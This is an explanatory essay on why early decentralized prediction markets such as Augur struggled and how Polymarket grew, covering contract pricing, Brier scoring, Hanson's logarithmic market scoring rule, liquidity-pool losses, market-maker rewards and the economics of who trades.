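# Why decentralized prediction markets struggled and what forecasting infrastructure needs

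## Prediction markets, blockchains and forecasting tournaments

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The most common type, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price in cents is roughly the event's percentage probability. Three economists at the University of Iowa opened the best-known academic prediction market in 1988. Most prediction markets since then have had an operator (a company or university) that holds the traders' money, chooses the questions and declares the results. From 2014 on, some programmers and researchers tried to design markets that didn't need an operator.

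Augur, the first widely known decentralized prediction market, attracted few traders. Polymarket, which opened in 2020, grew very large after giving up much of the original design. "Struggled" therefore describes only the early platforms, and the later growth needs explaining too. Even a busy market can have inaccurate prices, and an accurate price can be useless for making decisions, which matters a good deal to people who want forecasts to help them decide what to do about advanced AI.

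### The life of a one-dollar contract

When a platform lists a question on whether a city's mayor will win re-election on November 3, somebody has to write rules for it. On Polymarket, these rules specify the source that will decide the answer, the earliest date the market can close, and how to handle awkward cases.

A new Polymarket market gets its first price when a Yes offer and a No offer add up to $1. Suppose Ana offers 54 cents for a Yes share on the mayor winning the election, and Ben offers 46 cents for a No share. The platform takes their combined dollar and creates one share for each of them. A week later, a good poll for the mayor comes out, and Ana sells her share to Chloe for 70 cents. Ana has made 16 cents and no longer has a financial stake in the election.

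The mayor wins, so the market resolves to Yes. Resolution is the step of deciding which outcome occurred under the contract's rules, and settlement is the payment that follows. Chloe hands in her share for $1 and is 30 cents up, while Ben's share is worthless and he is down 46 cents. The gains and losses cancel because Chloe's dollar is the one Ana and Ben paid in at the start. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), who survey more than a hundred blockchain market projects in *SoK*, see resale as the key difference between a prediction market and a bookmaker. All Yes shares are identical, so traders can sell them on freely, as Ana did to Chloe, whereas a bookmaker's bet names one customer and carries that customer's odds. A prediction market also holds enough money from the first trade onward to cover every outcome, while a bookmaker may not have the money it promises to pay. The market's operator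 therefore has no financial reason to dispute a winning bet.

A price of 54 cents can be read as a 54% chance because it is a reasonable summary of what traders believe, weighted by how much each will stake. Someone who thinks the mayor has a 60% chance values a Yes share at 60 cents, so they expect to gain 6 cents on average by buying at 54. Someone who thinks the chance is 45% expects to gain by selling. If enough people with money hold the first opinion, their buying pushes the price up until the shares are no longer a bargain. The price settles where the two sides balance.

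The first qualification is that a contract has two prices. The bid is the most anyone will currently pay, and the ask is the least anyone will accept. In an example from Polymarket's documentation, the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, so the site shows the midpoint, 37%. Traders may not be able to trade at 37 cents. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the last traded price, which may be old in a quiet market. The documentation's claim that the price "directly represents" the market's belief is therefore too strong when the gap is wide.

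The gap also explains why displayed prices don't always add up to $1. They ought to, because exactly one outcome of a well-formed question can win, so a "complete set" of one share in each outcome is worth $1. Colyer (2017), in *On decentralizing prediction markets and order books*, explains how traders can profit from some deviations. If the bids add up to $1.05, a trader can buy a complete set for $1, sell the shares separately and keep 5 cents. If the asks add up to 98 cents, the trader can buy the shares separately and redeem the set for $1. But displayed prices can stray from $1 without offering this profit. In September 2016, Hillary Clinton's vote-share contract was priced at 57 cents and Donald Trump's at 45, although their shares of the two-party vote had to total 100% (University of Iowa, 2016). Prices also differ from probabilities because of fees and because money tied up in a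 contract for a year usually earns no interest.

### Blockchain, smart contract, stablecoin, oracle

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Users sign transactions and broadcast them to these computers. Some of the computers, called miners in Bitcoin, group the transactions into blocks, and the rest accept a block only if it follows the shared rules. No single company can secretly change an old entry or shut down the ledger.

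A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Ethereum, a blockchain that started in 2015, made such programs practical. For the mayor's election, the program would take Ana and Ben's dollar, issue the two shares as tokens, and pay $1 for the winning token.

The dollar itself is a problem, since early blockchains had only their own volatile currencies. Peterson and Krug (2015), in *Augur*, the plan for that platform, pointed out that two people betting in Bitcoin on something a year away would also be exposed to a year of Bitcoin's price swings. A stablecoin is a token designed to stay worth one dollar, and Polymarket built its original system on one called USDC. (It does bring back a company that everybody must trust, in this case Circle, the issuer.)

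An oracle supplies a blockchain with information about the outside world. A smart contract cannot look up an election result, so some person, data feed or voting system has to enter it. Bitcoin Magazine's *Sztorc* gives the sports network ESPN as a familiar example of an oracle for scores. The Associated Press once experimented with writing US election results into Ethereum. Polymarket uses an optimistic oracle, UMA, for most questions. Anyone may propose an answer and back it with a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it in time.

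### Tournaments and the Brier score

In a forecasting tournament, people submit probabilities and are ranked by a scoring rule. They don't trade, so they need neither money nor someone to take the other side of a bet. The organizer can combine their forecasts into one.

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gave the mayor a 70% chance of winning and the mayor won, the score is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If the mayor had lost, it would have been (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

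Because the error is squared, forecasters who want the lowest average score do best on average by reporting what they believe. A person who believes 70% and reports it can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person exaggerates to 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The same formula can score market prices. A price of 54 cents, taken as a forecast of 54%, scores about 0.21 after the mayor's win. Markets and tournaments can therefore be compared on the same scale, though one question provides almost no evidence of skill and any serious comparison averages over many.

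### Why people wanted to remove the operator

The early designers kept returning to the case of Intrade, an Irish site that many people followed for its odds on US presidential elections. It halted trading in March 2013. Sethi's *A Prediction Market Mystery* reproduces the closure notice, which mentioned possible "financial irregularities." Intrade closed every open contract at its estimated market value on March 10, so bets on later events ended before their outcomes were known. CNNMoney's *Intrade faces liquidation* (2013) reported that a month later the company was $700,000 short and was asking members with more than $1,000 in their accounts to delay withdrawing it. A director said Intrade would try to return all the money but could not promise to.

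Peterson and Krug instead blamed Intrade's closure on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, which had sued it in November 2012. They concluded that governments will find a way to shut down any website they dislike, and added that Congress had forced the Pentagon's research agency to abandon prediction markets too. Both accounts have some merit, but they call for different remedies. Missing customer money is a custody problem, which a smart contract can address fairly directly by holding the stakes. Censorship is harder to prevent, because doing so requires that there be nobody left for a regulator to sue.

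Bettors also faced limits on what they could bet on and how much. Paul Sztorc, a statistician and an Intrade enthusiast, complained in Bitcoin Magazine's *The Truth Behind Truthcoin* that operators accepted only a few topics. The legal American markets were small by design. According to a letter from the CFTC (2014), Iowa's market capped each person at $500 per contract and each election at 2,000 traders. In the same letter, the CFTC allowed Victoria University of Wellington to run a similar market, PredictIt, with caps of $850 and 5,000. The university had argued that higher caps would make the market more accurate, because one person can move the price of a thinly traded contract.

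Traders in a market without an operator still have to trust someone to report the result. Colyer quotes the obvious fraud, which is to buy cheap shares in an unlikely outcome and then declare that it happened. Anyone who decides outcomes can do this, whether a company, a hired judge or a crowd of voters who hold the losing shares.

### Two designs from 2014

Two groups worked out full answers in 2014, independently of each other, and disagreed about nearly everything.

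*Truthcoin* (Sztorc, 2015) describes a prediction market system that runs on a separate blockchain attached to Bitcoin, where anyone can open a market on any subject. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price to buyers and sellers, takes the other side of each trade, so the first trader doesn't have to wait for a second. Whoever creates a market sets the opening odds and puts up a fund that the program may lose. Holders of a special token vote on outcomes, and voters who depart from the consensus lose some of their holdings. The abstract describes these voters as "self-selected, anonymous, greedy users", and the design relies on their greed to keep them honest.

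The other design, from Jeremy Clark and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, poses no financial risk to the market's creator. A trader pays one coin for a complete set of shares and sells any that seem overpriced through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Colyer repeats the paper's example of Alice, who thinks a candidate is overrated. She buys a set for 1 coin and sells the candidate's share for 0.24. When he drops out, she buys a share back for 0.001, completes her set and redeems it for 1 coin, making a profit of 0.239.

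The group preferred to let traders choose the arbiters who decide outcomes. Its own summary, Princeton CITP's *On Decentralizing Prediction Markets and Order Books* (2014), says that an arbiter may cheat. The group counted on reputation and future fees to discourage this, and traders who distrust one arbiter can go to a market that uses another. The group had no plans to build any of this and described the paper as a map of the options.

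Rahman and colleagues compared later platforms with Truthcoin and the Princeton design. Augur and its early rival Gnosis closely followed Truthcoin. Polymarket is closer to the Princeton design, or a hybrid of the two.

| | Truthcoin | Princeton design | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open a market | Anyone | Anyone | The company controls the list |
| Creator's money at risk | Yes, up to a limit | No | No |
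| How people trade | Automated market maker | Order book | Automated market maker at first, now an order book |
| Who decides the outcome | Vote of token holders | Chosen arbiter | Proposed answer; token vote if disputed |

As the first row shows, both founding designs let anyone ask any question, but Polymarket does not. It still counts as decentralized under the survey's definition, which requires at least one operation, such as trading or closing a market, to be open without permission. The company also runs the computer that matches orders, and only the resulting trades settle on the blockchain.

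Polymarket's success does not settle whether the Princeton group or Sztorc was right. The survey attributes that success to going against the trend, but it classified designs and did not test which features brought in traders. Clark co-wrote both the survey and the Princeton paper. Polymarket also had a stablecoin from the start and a well-timed presidential election. The survey lists as an open question whether any of these design choices makes prices more accurate.

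### Timeline

- **1988:** The Iowa market opens after Jesse Jackson's surprise win in Michigan's Democratic primary. About 100 investors from the campus come closer to the presidential vote shares than most polls.
- **1993:** CFTC staff agree to leave the Iowa market alone, provided it stays small and academic.
- **2013:** Intrade closes in March. Late in the year, the plan for Ethereum gives decentralized prediction markets a few paragraphs.
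- **2014:** Truthcoin and the Princeton paper appear. In October, CFTC staff clear the way for PredictIt.
- **2015:** Ethereum starts running, and Peterson and Krug publish their plan for Augur.
- **2018:** Augur is live, and users open "assassination markets" on it. A US court orders Intrade and its sister company to pay $3 million, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7758-18* (2018).
- **2020–2021:** Polymarket opens, followed by Kalshi, a centralized exchange under CFTC regulation.
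- **2024:** The US presidential election brings Polymarket into mainstream news. In October its political markets trade about $3.0 billion, by the Pew Research Center's count.
- **2025:** PredictIt's cap rises to $3,500 per contract and its limit on trader numbers goes, as Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal* (2025) reported in July. Polymarket readmits US customers in December.
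- **2026:** Polymarket begins replacing its exchange software and the token it pays out in. In July it trades about $12.9 billion by Pew's count, of which $10.6 billion is on sports.

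## Who supplies liquidity and what it costs

Polymarket's trading volume runs to billions of dollars a month, but every new market starts with no trades. The first trader needs somebody to take the other side and lose whatever the first trader gains. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a designer must either find someone willing to put up money and perhaps lose it, or make the first trader wait for a second. The same problem returns whenever there is little trading in a market. Liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price far, usually comes from market makers. These are people or programs that always offer to both buy and sell, and they need a reason to keep doing so.

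### Three ways to open a market

Truthcoin proposed a loss fund paid for by the market's creator, or sponsor, and the first version of Augur copied it. Ana buys her Yes shares from the program immediately, and if the mayor wins, part of her winnings comes from that fund.

With splitting, the Princeton group's method, Ana buys a complete set for $1 and offers the No share for sale. No sponsor risks anything, but Ana has no bet until Ben buys the No share. Augur switched to splitting in its second version, and Polymarket's original system also used it.

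Kalshi, like Intrade before it, uses matching. A share exists only once two traders take opposite sides at the same price. Their stakes cover the payout, so the exchange bears no risk. But Rahman and colleagues think matching is unsuitable for smart contracts because it needs a central order book, which is too expensive to run on a blockchain at scale.

Only the loss fund gives the first trader an immediate price, so it matters a good deal how much the fund can lose.

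### Hanson's rule

The standard way to price shares from a loss fund comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) considers a question that one person knows something about, while everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. Nobody will bet against the expert, so the expert's knowledge never reaches the price. A tournament's scoring rule avoids this problem because it can pay a single person for an honest probability. But if many people answer, the organizer is left with many different forecasts.

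Hanson's solution was to let people take turns with one scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current forecast and collect what the new one earns, if they pay the previous forecaster what the old one earns. The sponsor therefore pays only the last forecaster.

Traders don't see any of this. They buy shares from a program, and the arithmetic comes to the same thing. In the logarithmic version, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analyses in detail, the program keeps track of a cost function:

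C(q) = b ln Σ exp(q_i/b)

Here q_i is the number of shares the program has sold in outcome i, and b is a dollar amount that the sponsor chooses. A trade costs the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The price of outcome i is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1. With a larger b, each share moves the price less, but the sponsor's maximum loss is higher. That maximum is b ln n when n outcomes start at equal odds.

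On a yes-or-no question with b = $1,000, the price opens at 50 cents and the sponsor risks at most $1,000 × ln 2, or $693. A trader who believes the chance is 80% buys Yes shares until the price reaches 80 cents, about 1,386 in all. Because the price rises as she buys, she pays $916, an average of 66 cents a share.

| Traders push Yes to | Shares sold | Traders have paid | Sponsor loses if Yes | Sponsor gains if No |
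|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65¢ | 619 | $357 | $262 | $357 |
| 80¢ | 1,386 | $916 | $470 | $916 |
| 95¢ | 2,944 | $2,303 | $642 | $2,303 |
| 99¢ | 4,595 | $3,912 | $683 | $3,912 |

If 80% is right, the trader has an 80% chance of winning $470 and a 20% chance of losing $916, so she makes about $193 on average. That is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The divergence is the average of ln(right probability / market probability) across the outcomes, weighted by the right probabilities, which here is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193. It is zero if the market was already right. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) traces this result to Hanson's 2007 paper. Similarly, *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on markets in combined bets, shows that if the closing prices are right, the sponsor's expected loss is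 b times the divergence between closing and opening prices.

The sponsor's cost doesn't depend on the number of traders. If one person moves the price from 50 to 65 cents and another moves it from 65 to 80, they split the same $193, with about $139 going to the first and $54 to the second. If someone pushes the price to 80 cents for no good reason and someone else pushes it back to 50, the sponsor pays nothing, and the second trader's profit, on average, comes from the first trader.

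### Buying information at a known price

A sponsor can therefore set a budget for a forecast in advance. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls b the price of one bit of information, which is the amount needed to settle a fifty-fifty question. That is correct if the logarithm is to base 2. With the natural logarithm, one bit costs $693 at b = $1,000. At that setting, a foundation could fund 100 yes-or-no questions for no more than $69,300, however many people trade.

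An expected profit of $193 doesn't pay for much research. If a trader needs a week to work out that the chance is 80%, and wants $5,000 for the week, then b has to be about $26,000 and the sponsor's maximum loss about $18,000. The trader also needs the cash to make the trade and must be willing to accept a 20% chance of losing all of it. The LessWrong post suggests choosing b according to how important the question is, which seems right, though it makes important questions more expensive to sponsor.

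The $693 limit also depends on opening at equal odds. Hanson advises sponsors to open at their own best estimate, because they then pay only for what traders add to it. This can keep the average cost low but make the largest possible loss much higher. At b = $1,000, if a sponsor opens a question at 10% and that was a fair estimate, the expected cost is at most $325, but the loss can approach $2,303 if the event happens and traders predicted it.

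Hanson shows that with the logarithmic rule, a sponsor who has paid for forecasts on rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday can also have forecasts on every combination of the three at no extra subsidy. However, the computation needed to update the prices can become unmanageable as the number of questions grows.

The sponsor pays for the information and everyone else reads the price for free, so too few people may volunteer to be sponsors. The program also rewards quick reactions as much as research. If the mayor's victory is on television while the market is still open at 80 cents, the first person to trade takes what remains of the fund, and the sponsor has paid for information that was about to be free.

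### Why liquidity pools lose money on outcome shares

Blockchain developers adopted the automated market maker but funded it differently. Gnosis developed alternatives to Hanson's formula, and the exchange Uniswap combined one of them with a shared pool where anyone could deposit tokens. Depositors contribute because they expect to earn trading fees, not because they want to buy a forecast.

Uniswap's original rule keeps the product of the two token balances constant. A pool that starts with 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, bought for $1,000, opens with Yes at 50 cents. As the mayor's chances improve, traders take Yes shares out and leave No shares behind. When Yes reaches 80 cents, the pool holds 500 Yes shares and 2,000 No shares, worth $800 together. At 99 cents the pool is worth $199, while a depositor who had kept the original 1,000 pairs would still have $1,000.

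When a pool holds two ordinary currencies, the price may drift back and undo the depositors' loss, which is why traders call it "impermanent". In a prediction market, one of the two outcome shares is sure to become permanently worthless. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) prove in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* that the pool's value falls to zero at resolution for a broad class of pricing formulas, including Hanson's. Only fees or an early withdrawal can spare depositors a total loss.

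Depositors lose money to whoever trades first on news. A pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it, so after a good poll for the mayor, the fastest trader can still buy at the old price. Economists call this loss "loss-versus-rebalancing". Moallemi and colleagues observe that it is the same as the subsidy in Hanson's scheme. Depositors who came to earn fees are unwilling to bear it, unlike a sponsor who wants the price corrected.

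In *pm-AMM*, Moallemi and Robinson (2024) design a pool specifically for outcome shares. Their design changes when the loss occurs but doesn't eliminate it. They say no formula can, except one that never trades. If V(p) is the pool's value at price p, the pool loses money at a rate equal to half the curvature of V times the variance of the price. In a standard pool, this loss becomes very large near 0 and 100% as a fraction of what the pool holds. The pm-AMM's curve keeps this fraction the same at every price, so in practice it offers more shares around 50% and fewer at the extremes.

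A second version also shrinks the pool as the deadline approaches, in proportion to the square root of the time left, so it offers half as much liquidity with one week left as with four. This keeps the expected loss steady even though prices can swing sharply near a deadline. The designers concede that it also leaves less liquidity in the final days, when people may most want to trade.

The formula assumes that news arrives at a predictable rate, as it does in a basketball game, where the lead changes in small steps. Moallemi and Robinson say soccer fits less well, because goals are rare, and a market on whether an earthquake will strike doesn't fit at all. The 2026 paper with Zhu derives curves for several other patterns of news. Uniswap's old rule is already the even-loss curve if the logarithm of the odds moves as a random walk. These curves are theoretical ways to spread a loss, which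 someone must still be willing to pay.

### Polymarket's order book and what it pays market makers

Polymarket had moved away from pools two years before the pm-AMM appeared. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets*, Singh (2025) used blockchain records of 2,643 pools to reconstruct how depositors fared. When Singh grouped the pools by trading volume, the average loss exceeded the average fees in every group. Only 26% of depositors made money. The depositor who earned the most in fees, about $131,000, lost $489,000 on the shares.

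The profitable depositors mostly arrived late, when one outcome was already priced at around 75 or 80 cents, and left before resolution. Some deposited money for less than five minutes to earn the fee on a single trade. These are sensible ways to avoid the loss, but they leave less liquidity in the uncertain period when a forecast would be most useful.

Polymarket switched to an order book in late 2022, most likely because of the losses. A market maker using an order book can cancel an offer when news breaks, whereas a pool keeps selling at the old price. Constant cancelling would be slow and costly on a blockchain, so Polymarket matches orders on its own computer. This has created a new weakness. Rahman and colleagues cite research on attackers who deliberately make an order fail after it is matched but before the blockchain settles it.

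*An In-Depth Overview of Polymarket's Market Making Rewards Program* explains that Polymarket also shows each order in both the Yes and No order books. It can do this because an offer to buy Yes at 40 cents is equivalent to an offer to sell No at 60.

Market makers seem to have done much better under the new system. Singh found that 76% of 787 market makers profited from trading, before counting any payments from Polymarket. This isn't directly comparable with the 26%, because Singh counted only people who had bought and sold repeatedly in at least five markets. The profits may also include some ordinary betting. The most successful "market maker" on the list made 15,179 purchases and 680 sales, which looks more like backing winners than earning the gap between bid and ask. Still, the pools did badly enough that market makers probably did do better under the new system.

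Liquidity suppliers can receive two kinds of payment on top of trading profits. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes the first, which goes to people with offers waiting in the order book, whether or not anyone accepts them. If v is the furthest an offer may be from the midpoint and s is its actual distance, each share offered scores ((v − s)/v)². With a limit of 3 cents, an offer 1 cent away scores four times as much as one 2 cents away. Offers on both sides score more than offers on one side, and one-sided offers score nothing when the price is below 10 cents or above 90. Polymarket samples the book once a minute and divides each market's daily reward by score. Singh counted about $9.3 million in these payments between November 2023 and July 2025, of which 22% went to five addresses.

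The second payment rewards completed trades. People who accept an existing offer pay a fee, and Polymarket's *Maker Rebates* promises a share of it to the person who made the offer. The standard scheme starts at $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days, so it is for professionals. A market maker in the fourth tier receives $15 of every $100 in fees. An earlier help page, Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, said only 15-minute cryptocurrency markets charged these fees, but they now apply to politics, economics, sports and most other categories.

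Polymarket's liquidity rewards pay people to keep orders close to the current price, whether or not that price is right, while Hanson's subsidy pays whoever moves the price toward the right answer. Some of Polymarket's money may still reach informed traders, since market makers with steady income from rewards can afford to lose to them occasionally, but the sponsor has no formula for how much. Polymarket also has a category for sponsored rewards, so the company need not be the only one paying. Its own priorities are commercial. In August 2026 it set aside an extra $1 million for markets on short-term cryptocurrency prices, more than half of it for five-minute contracts.

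None of this is unique to blockchains. Singh notes that conventional exchanges attract market makers with rebates and lower fees, much as Polymarket now does. Kalshi also pays for liquidity. It changes the list of eligible markets every week, according to *Liquidity Rewards*, a guide from 0xinsider, a site that tracks such payments. On either kind of platform, an obscure question gets professional market makers only if somebody pays them. The important difference is between paying for offers, as both companies do, and paying for corrections to the price, as Hanson proposed.

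### How thin most markets are

Even with these payments, trading is extremely uneven across markets. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers nearly every Polymarket market that opened from January 2023 to May 2026 and had since resolved, 802,863 in all. The median market traded $3,542 in total, and nearly a third traded less than $1,000. The mean was $84,404, because the top 1% of markets accounted for 62.4% of all volume and the top 10% for 88.6%. In the worked example above, a single trader spent $916 to move a price from 50 to 80 cents, about a quarter of the median market's total volume.

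About 43% of these markets are bets on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down in a 15-minute window, and many others are on sports totals or daily temperatures. Three-quarters of the sample dates from 2026, when Polymarket began listing such contracts in huge numbers. Because most of these markets aren't on questions people would recognize from the news, the median is a poor guide to a typical political question.

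The short crypto markets don't explain the low figures. About 70% of them reached $1,000, compared with about 67% of the rest, judging by Mahrous and Di Pietro's numbers. Among markets on similar topics from the same period, novel questions (those with no close predecessor) traded nearly four times as much as repeats. Mahrous and Di Pietro don't claim that novelty causes trading, and Polymarket may simply list a new kind of question when it expects demand.

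Volume is only a rough guide to liquidity, because a market can trade heavily for one evening and have an empty book for months. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) looked at who was on the other side of 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets. In the median market, the business was spread as widely as if 32 market makers had shared it equally. In the thinnest and most specialized ones, one to three accounts dominated. If one of those accounts stops trading, most of the market's liquidity may go with it. (The true concentration could be higher, as one firm can hold several accounts.)

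Large trades on unlikely events are especially hard to make. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 673 Polymarket markets in which one side cost between half a cent and 5 cents on September 24, 2026. In the 159 markets with the most money in the order book, a buyer of 10,000 shares typically paid 12% more than the midpoint price. In the rest, the order books ran out quickly. The paper compared the order books with a simulated $100,000 fund that sells long shots across many markets at once, as an insurer sells many policies. Outside the most liquid quarter of markets, the fund was either cheaper or the only seller able to fill the order in 64% of markets for orders of 10,000 shares, and in all of them for orders of 100,000.

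The books are so shallow partly because of the full backing that makes prediction markets safe. Whoever sells 10,000 shares at 2 cents each must lock up $9,800 of their own money until resolution for the chance to keep the buyer's $200. A fund that backs many long shots together needs less money because they are unlikely to all come in at once. However, the simulation assumed that the events were independent, an assumption the authors did not test. If one crisis set off several of them, the fund would face its largest claims at the same moment.

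## Entry costs and reasons to trade, from Augur to Polymarket

Market makers need customers, and Augur had very few. About 300 people used it on July 10, 2018, the day it opened. Less than a month later, only 66 people used it in 24 hours, according to CoinDesk's *Where Have All the Augur Users Gone?* By August 21 the daily count was below 50, according to figures from the research firm Diar reported in Fortune (2018).

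Some of Augur's trouble had nothing to do with prediction markets, because nearly every blockchain application had few users at the time. Augur's 300 users briefly put it ahead of CryptoKitties, a game for collecting digital cats that was then the most famous application on Ethereum. Bancor, a trading service that had raised $153 million, had 457 daily users.

### Placing a bet in 2018

To bet on the mayor through Augur, Ana would first have had to download a program, connect it to the Ethereum network, and wait while it caught up with the blockchain's records. In September 2018, CryptoSlate quoted one person who had tried twice and given up, and who said people don't want to wait hours for a program to sync. Ana would also have needed ether, Ethereum's currency, and a wallet, a program or device that holds the keys to her coins. BreakerMag's *The Hype, the Horror, and the Letdown of Prediction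 Market Augur* (2018) called this "a lot of steps to take" for a bet on whether a rapper would release an album.

Every transaction then cost Ana a network fee. Peterson and Krug had promised trading "at very low cost" and said the only significant expenses would be payments to market creators and to the people who report outcomes. They left out the network fee, which matters because it doesn't shrink with the bet. Say each transaction costs $1, and Ana stakes $10 at even odds. She pays $1 to buy and another $1 to collect if she wins, so she needs a 58% chance of winning to break even. On a $1,000 bet, the same fees would make little difference.

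Augur took bets and paid winners in ether. One ether cost more than $400 when Augur opened in July 2018 and $151.72 in Augur's weekly report of January 2019. Someone who staked one ether at even odds in July and won would have collected two ether in January, worth about $303, and so lost money in dollar terms. Bettors also had to wait for holders of Augur's token to report the result, which took about a week even when the report was undisputed.

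People who got through all this found mostly empty markets. BreakerMag counted about 1,200 markets in October 2018, and only about a tenth had anyone on the other side of the bet. In one market, the listed 65% chance that Augur's parent foundation would face regulatory action by the end of the year was the creator's opening offer, and nobody had put money on either side. Most of the money on Augur was on cryptocurrency prices. The only other subject among the ten largest markets was whether Donald Trump would win the Nobel Peace Prize. This fits the difficulty of getting started, since the people who already had ether and a wallet mostly followed cryptocurrency prices.

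Augur's open interest, the total value of contracts outstanding, passed $325,000 within a week of launch, according to CoinDesk's *Augur Betting Volumes Just Topped $1 Million (And They're Accelerating)*. Augur's January 2019 report put it at $2.04 million across 1,724 markets. Crowdfund Insider's *Augur “Prediction Market” Inflating User Numbers, Crypto Pundit Says* reported fund manager Alex Sunnarborg's objection that most of this money belonged to bets that had already closed, which would make the $2.04 million figure much too high.

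Joey Krug, Augur's co-founder, blamed the clunky software and the end of the soccer World Cup. He expected Augur to need two or three years before an average person could use it. Ryan Berckmans, who ran a site that listed Augur's markets, thought the main problem was liquidity. He compared Augur to a grocery store where shoppers don't come because there is no food, and nobody stocks food because there are no shoppers. At the time, 33 open markets had at least 10 ether on offer, and four had at least 250.

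I think Berckmans' explanation better accounts for why people left. The 300 first-day users had already installed the program and bought their ether, so those steps can't explain why most of these users were gone a month later. The steps better explain why so few other people came.

### Augur's later versions, Gnosis and Omen

The second version of Augur, released in July 2020, removed two of these obstacles. Traders bet in DAI, a stablecoin, and an undisputed result took a day instead of a week. But they still paid Ethereum's fees. CoinGape's *This Dapp Rocked in 2017 But Now Has No Users* reported that 117 people traded a total of $75,454 in one week. Augur Turbo followed in 2021. It ran on Polygon, a much cheaper blockchain, and took its results from automatic data feeds, but it didn't revive the platform.

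Gnosis also moved away from Truthcoin. Rahman and colleagues classify its 2019 platform, Sight, as issuing shares by splitting and leaving outcomes to a chosen arbiter. Omen, which opened in 2020 and used Gnosis's technology, looks even more like Polymarket. Both issued shares by splitting, and the survey lists an optimistic oracle for both. Omen stayed obscure, so those shared features can't explain Polymarket's growth.

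### What Polymarket changed

Polymarket's differences from the Augur of 2018 are mostly in what a customer has to do.

| Change | What the customer avoids | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bets in a dollar stablecoin | Ether's price swings | The company that issues the token |
| Sign-up by email | Installing software and guarding a key | The service that sets up the wallet |
| A cheaper blockchain, with some fees covered | Network fees that eat up small bets | A smaller network than Ethereum |
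| Order matching on the company's computer | Paying to place or cancel each offer | Polymarket, to match orders fairly |
| Questions chosen by the company | Searching through empty and duplicate markets | Polymarket, to list the questions that matter |

The first three changes reduced decentralization only a little. Traders rely on a few more companies, but the smart contracts still hold the stakes. Central matching reduces it further, because the company can refuse or delay an order. Having the company choose the questions reduces it most, because users can no longer open a market on anything they want.

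Polymarket was still not easy to use in 2024. Rahman and colleagues describe high friction for newcomers, and Americans had to get around a block on US users. Yet that October, a market on whom an HBO documentary would name as Bitcoin's inventor drew $44 million in trades in five days. The survey presents this as a benefit of decentralized markets, which can cover niche topics that mainstream betting sites would ignore. But Polymarket's staff chose that question, so the trading is better evidence that the company was good at picking newsworthy questions than that letting anyone list a market works.

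### If everyone trades on information

Lower costs only help people who already want to trade, and there is an old argument in economics that private information alone shouldn't give them a reason to. Suppose everyone agrees that the mayor has a 50% chance of winning, and Ana then sees a private poll. A good poll would raise the chance to 70%, and a bad one would lower it to 30%. Ana offers to sell Ben a Yes share for 50 cents. If information is her only reason to trade, Ben can infer that the poll was bad and the share is worth 30 cents. He won't pay more than that, and Ana gains nothing by selling at 30 cents, so they don't trade. Ben has still learned the poll's result from her offer.

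Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Their traders dislike risk and begin with holdings that no trade could improve for everyone. The traders are also all rational, and this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If these traders then receive private information, they cannot agree on a trade, but prices can still change and reveal what they know.

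Real traders are not like this, and many think they are smarter than whoever is on the other side. But the theorem still explains why a market needs people with some other reason to trade. Suppose Ben faces many anonymous sellers. A fraction s of them have seen a bad poll, and the rest have not and are selling because they need cash or enjoy betting. An offered Yes share is then worth 50 − 20s cents on average.

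If half the sellers are informed, Ben can pay 40 cents a share. Each uninformed seller then loses 10 cents a share, and each informed seller gains 10. If one seller in ten is informed, Ben can pay 48 cents, so uninformed sellers lose 2 cents a share and informed sellers gain 18. A larger proportion of uninformed traders therefore reduces the loss each of them takes per share and increases the profit for informed traders.

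Hanson calls such people noise traders, and in Overcoming Bias' *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch* he describes them as a free subsidy. In his view, a company whose employees won't trade for fun has only failed to get information for free. A market without noise traders can still pay for information directly, as the market maker he designed does.

### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to explain why prediction markets were so small. Their essay *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, May 2024) sorts traders in any market into savers, gamblers and sharps, and argues that prediction markets suit none of them.

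Savers want their money to grow. Shares and bonds pay a return because companies and governments put the money to use, whereas in a prediction market, before fees, one trader's gain is another's loss. Paying interest on stakes would help, but savers could earn interest elsewhere without betting.

Gamblers want excitement and a quick result. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon, but £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. About 42% of the betting volume on the 2020 US presidential election came in the final week. Most questions a policy analyst would ask take a long time to resolve and are dull to nearly everyone else.

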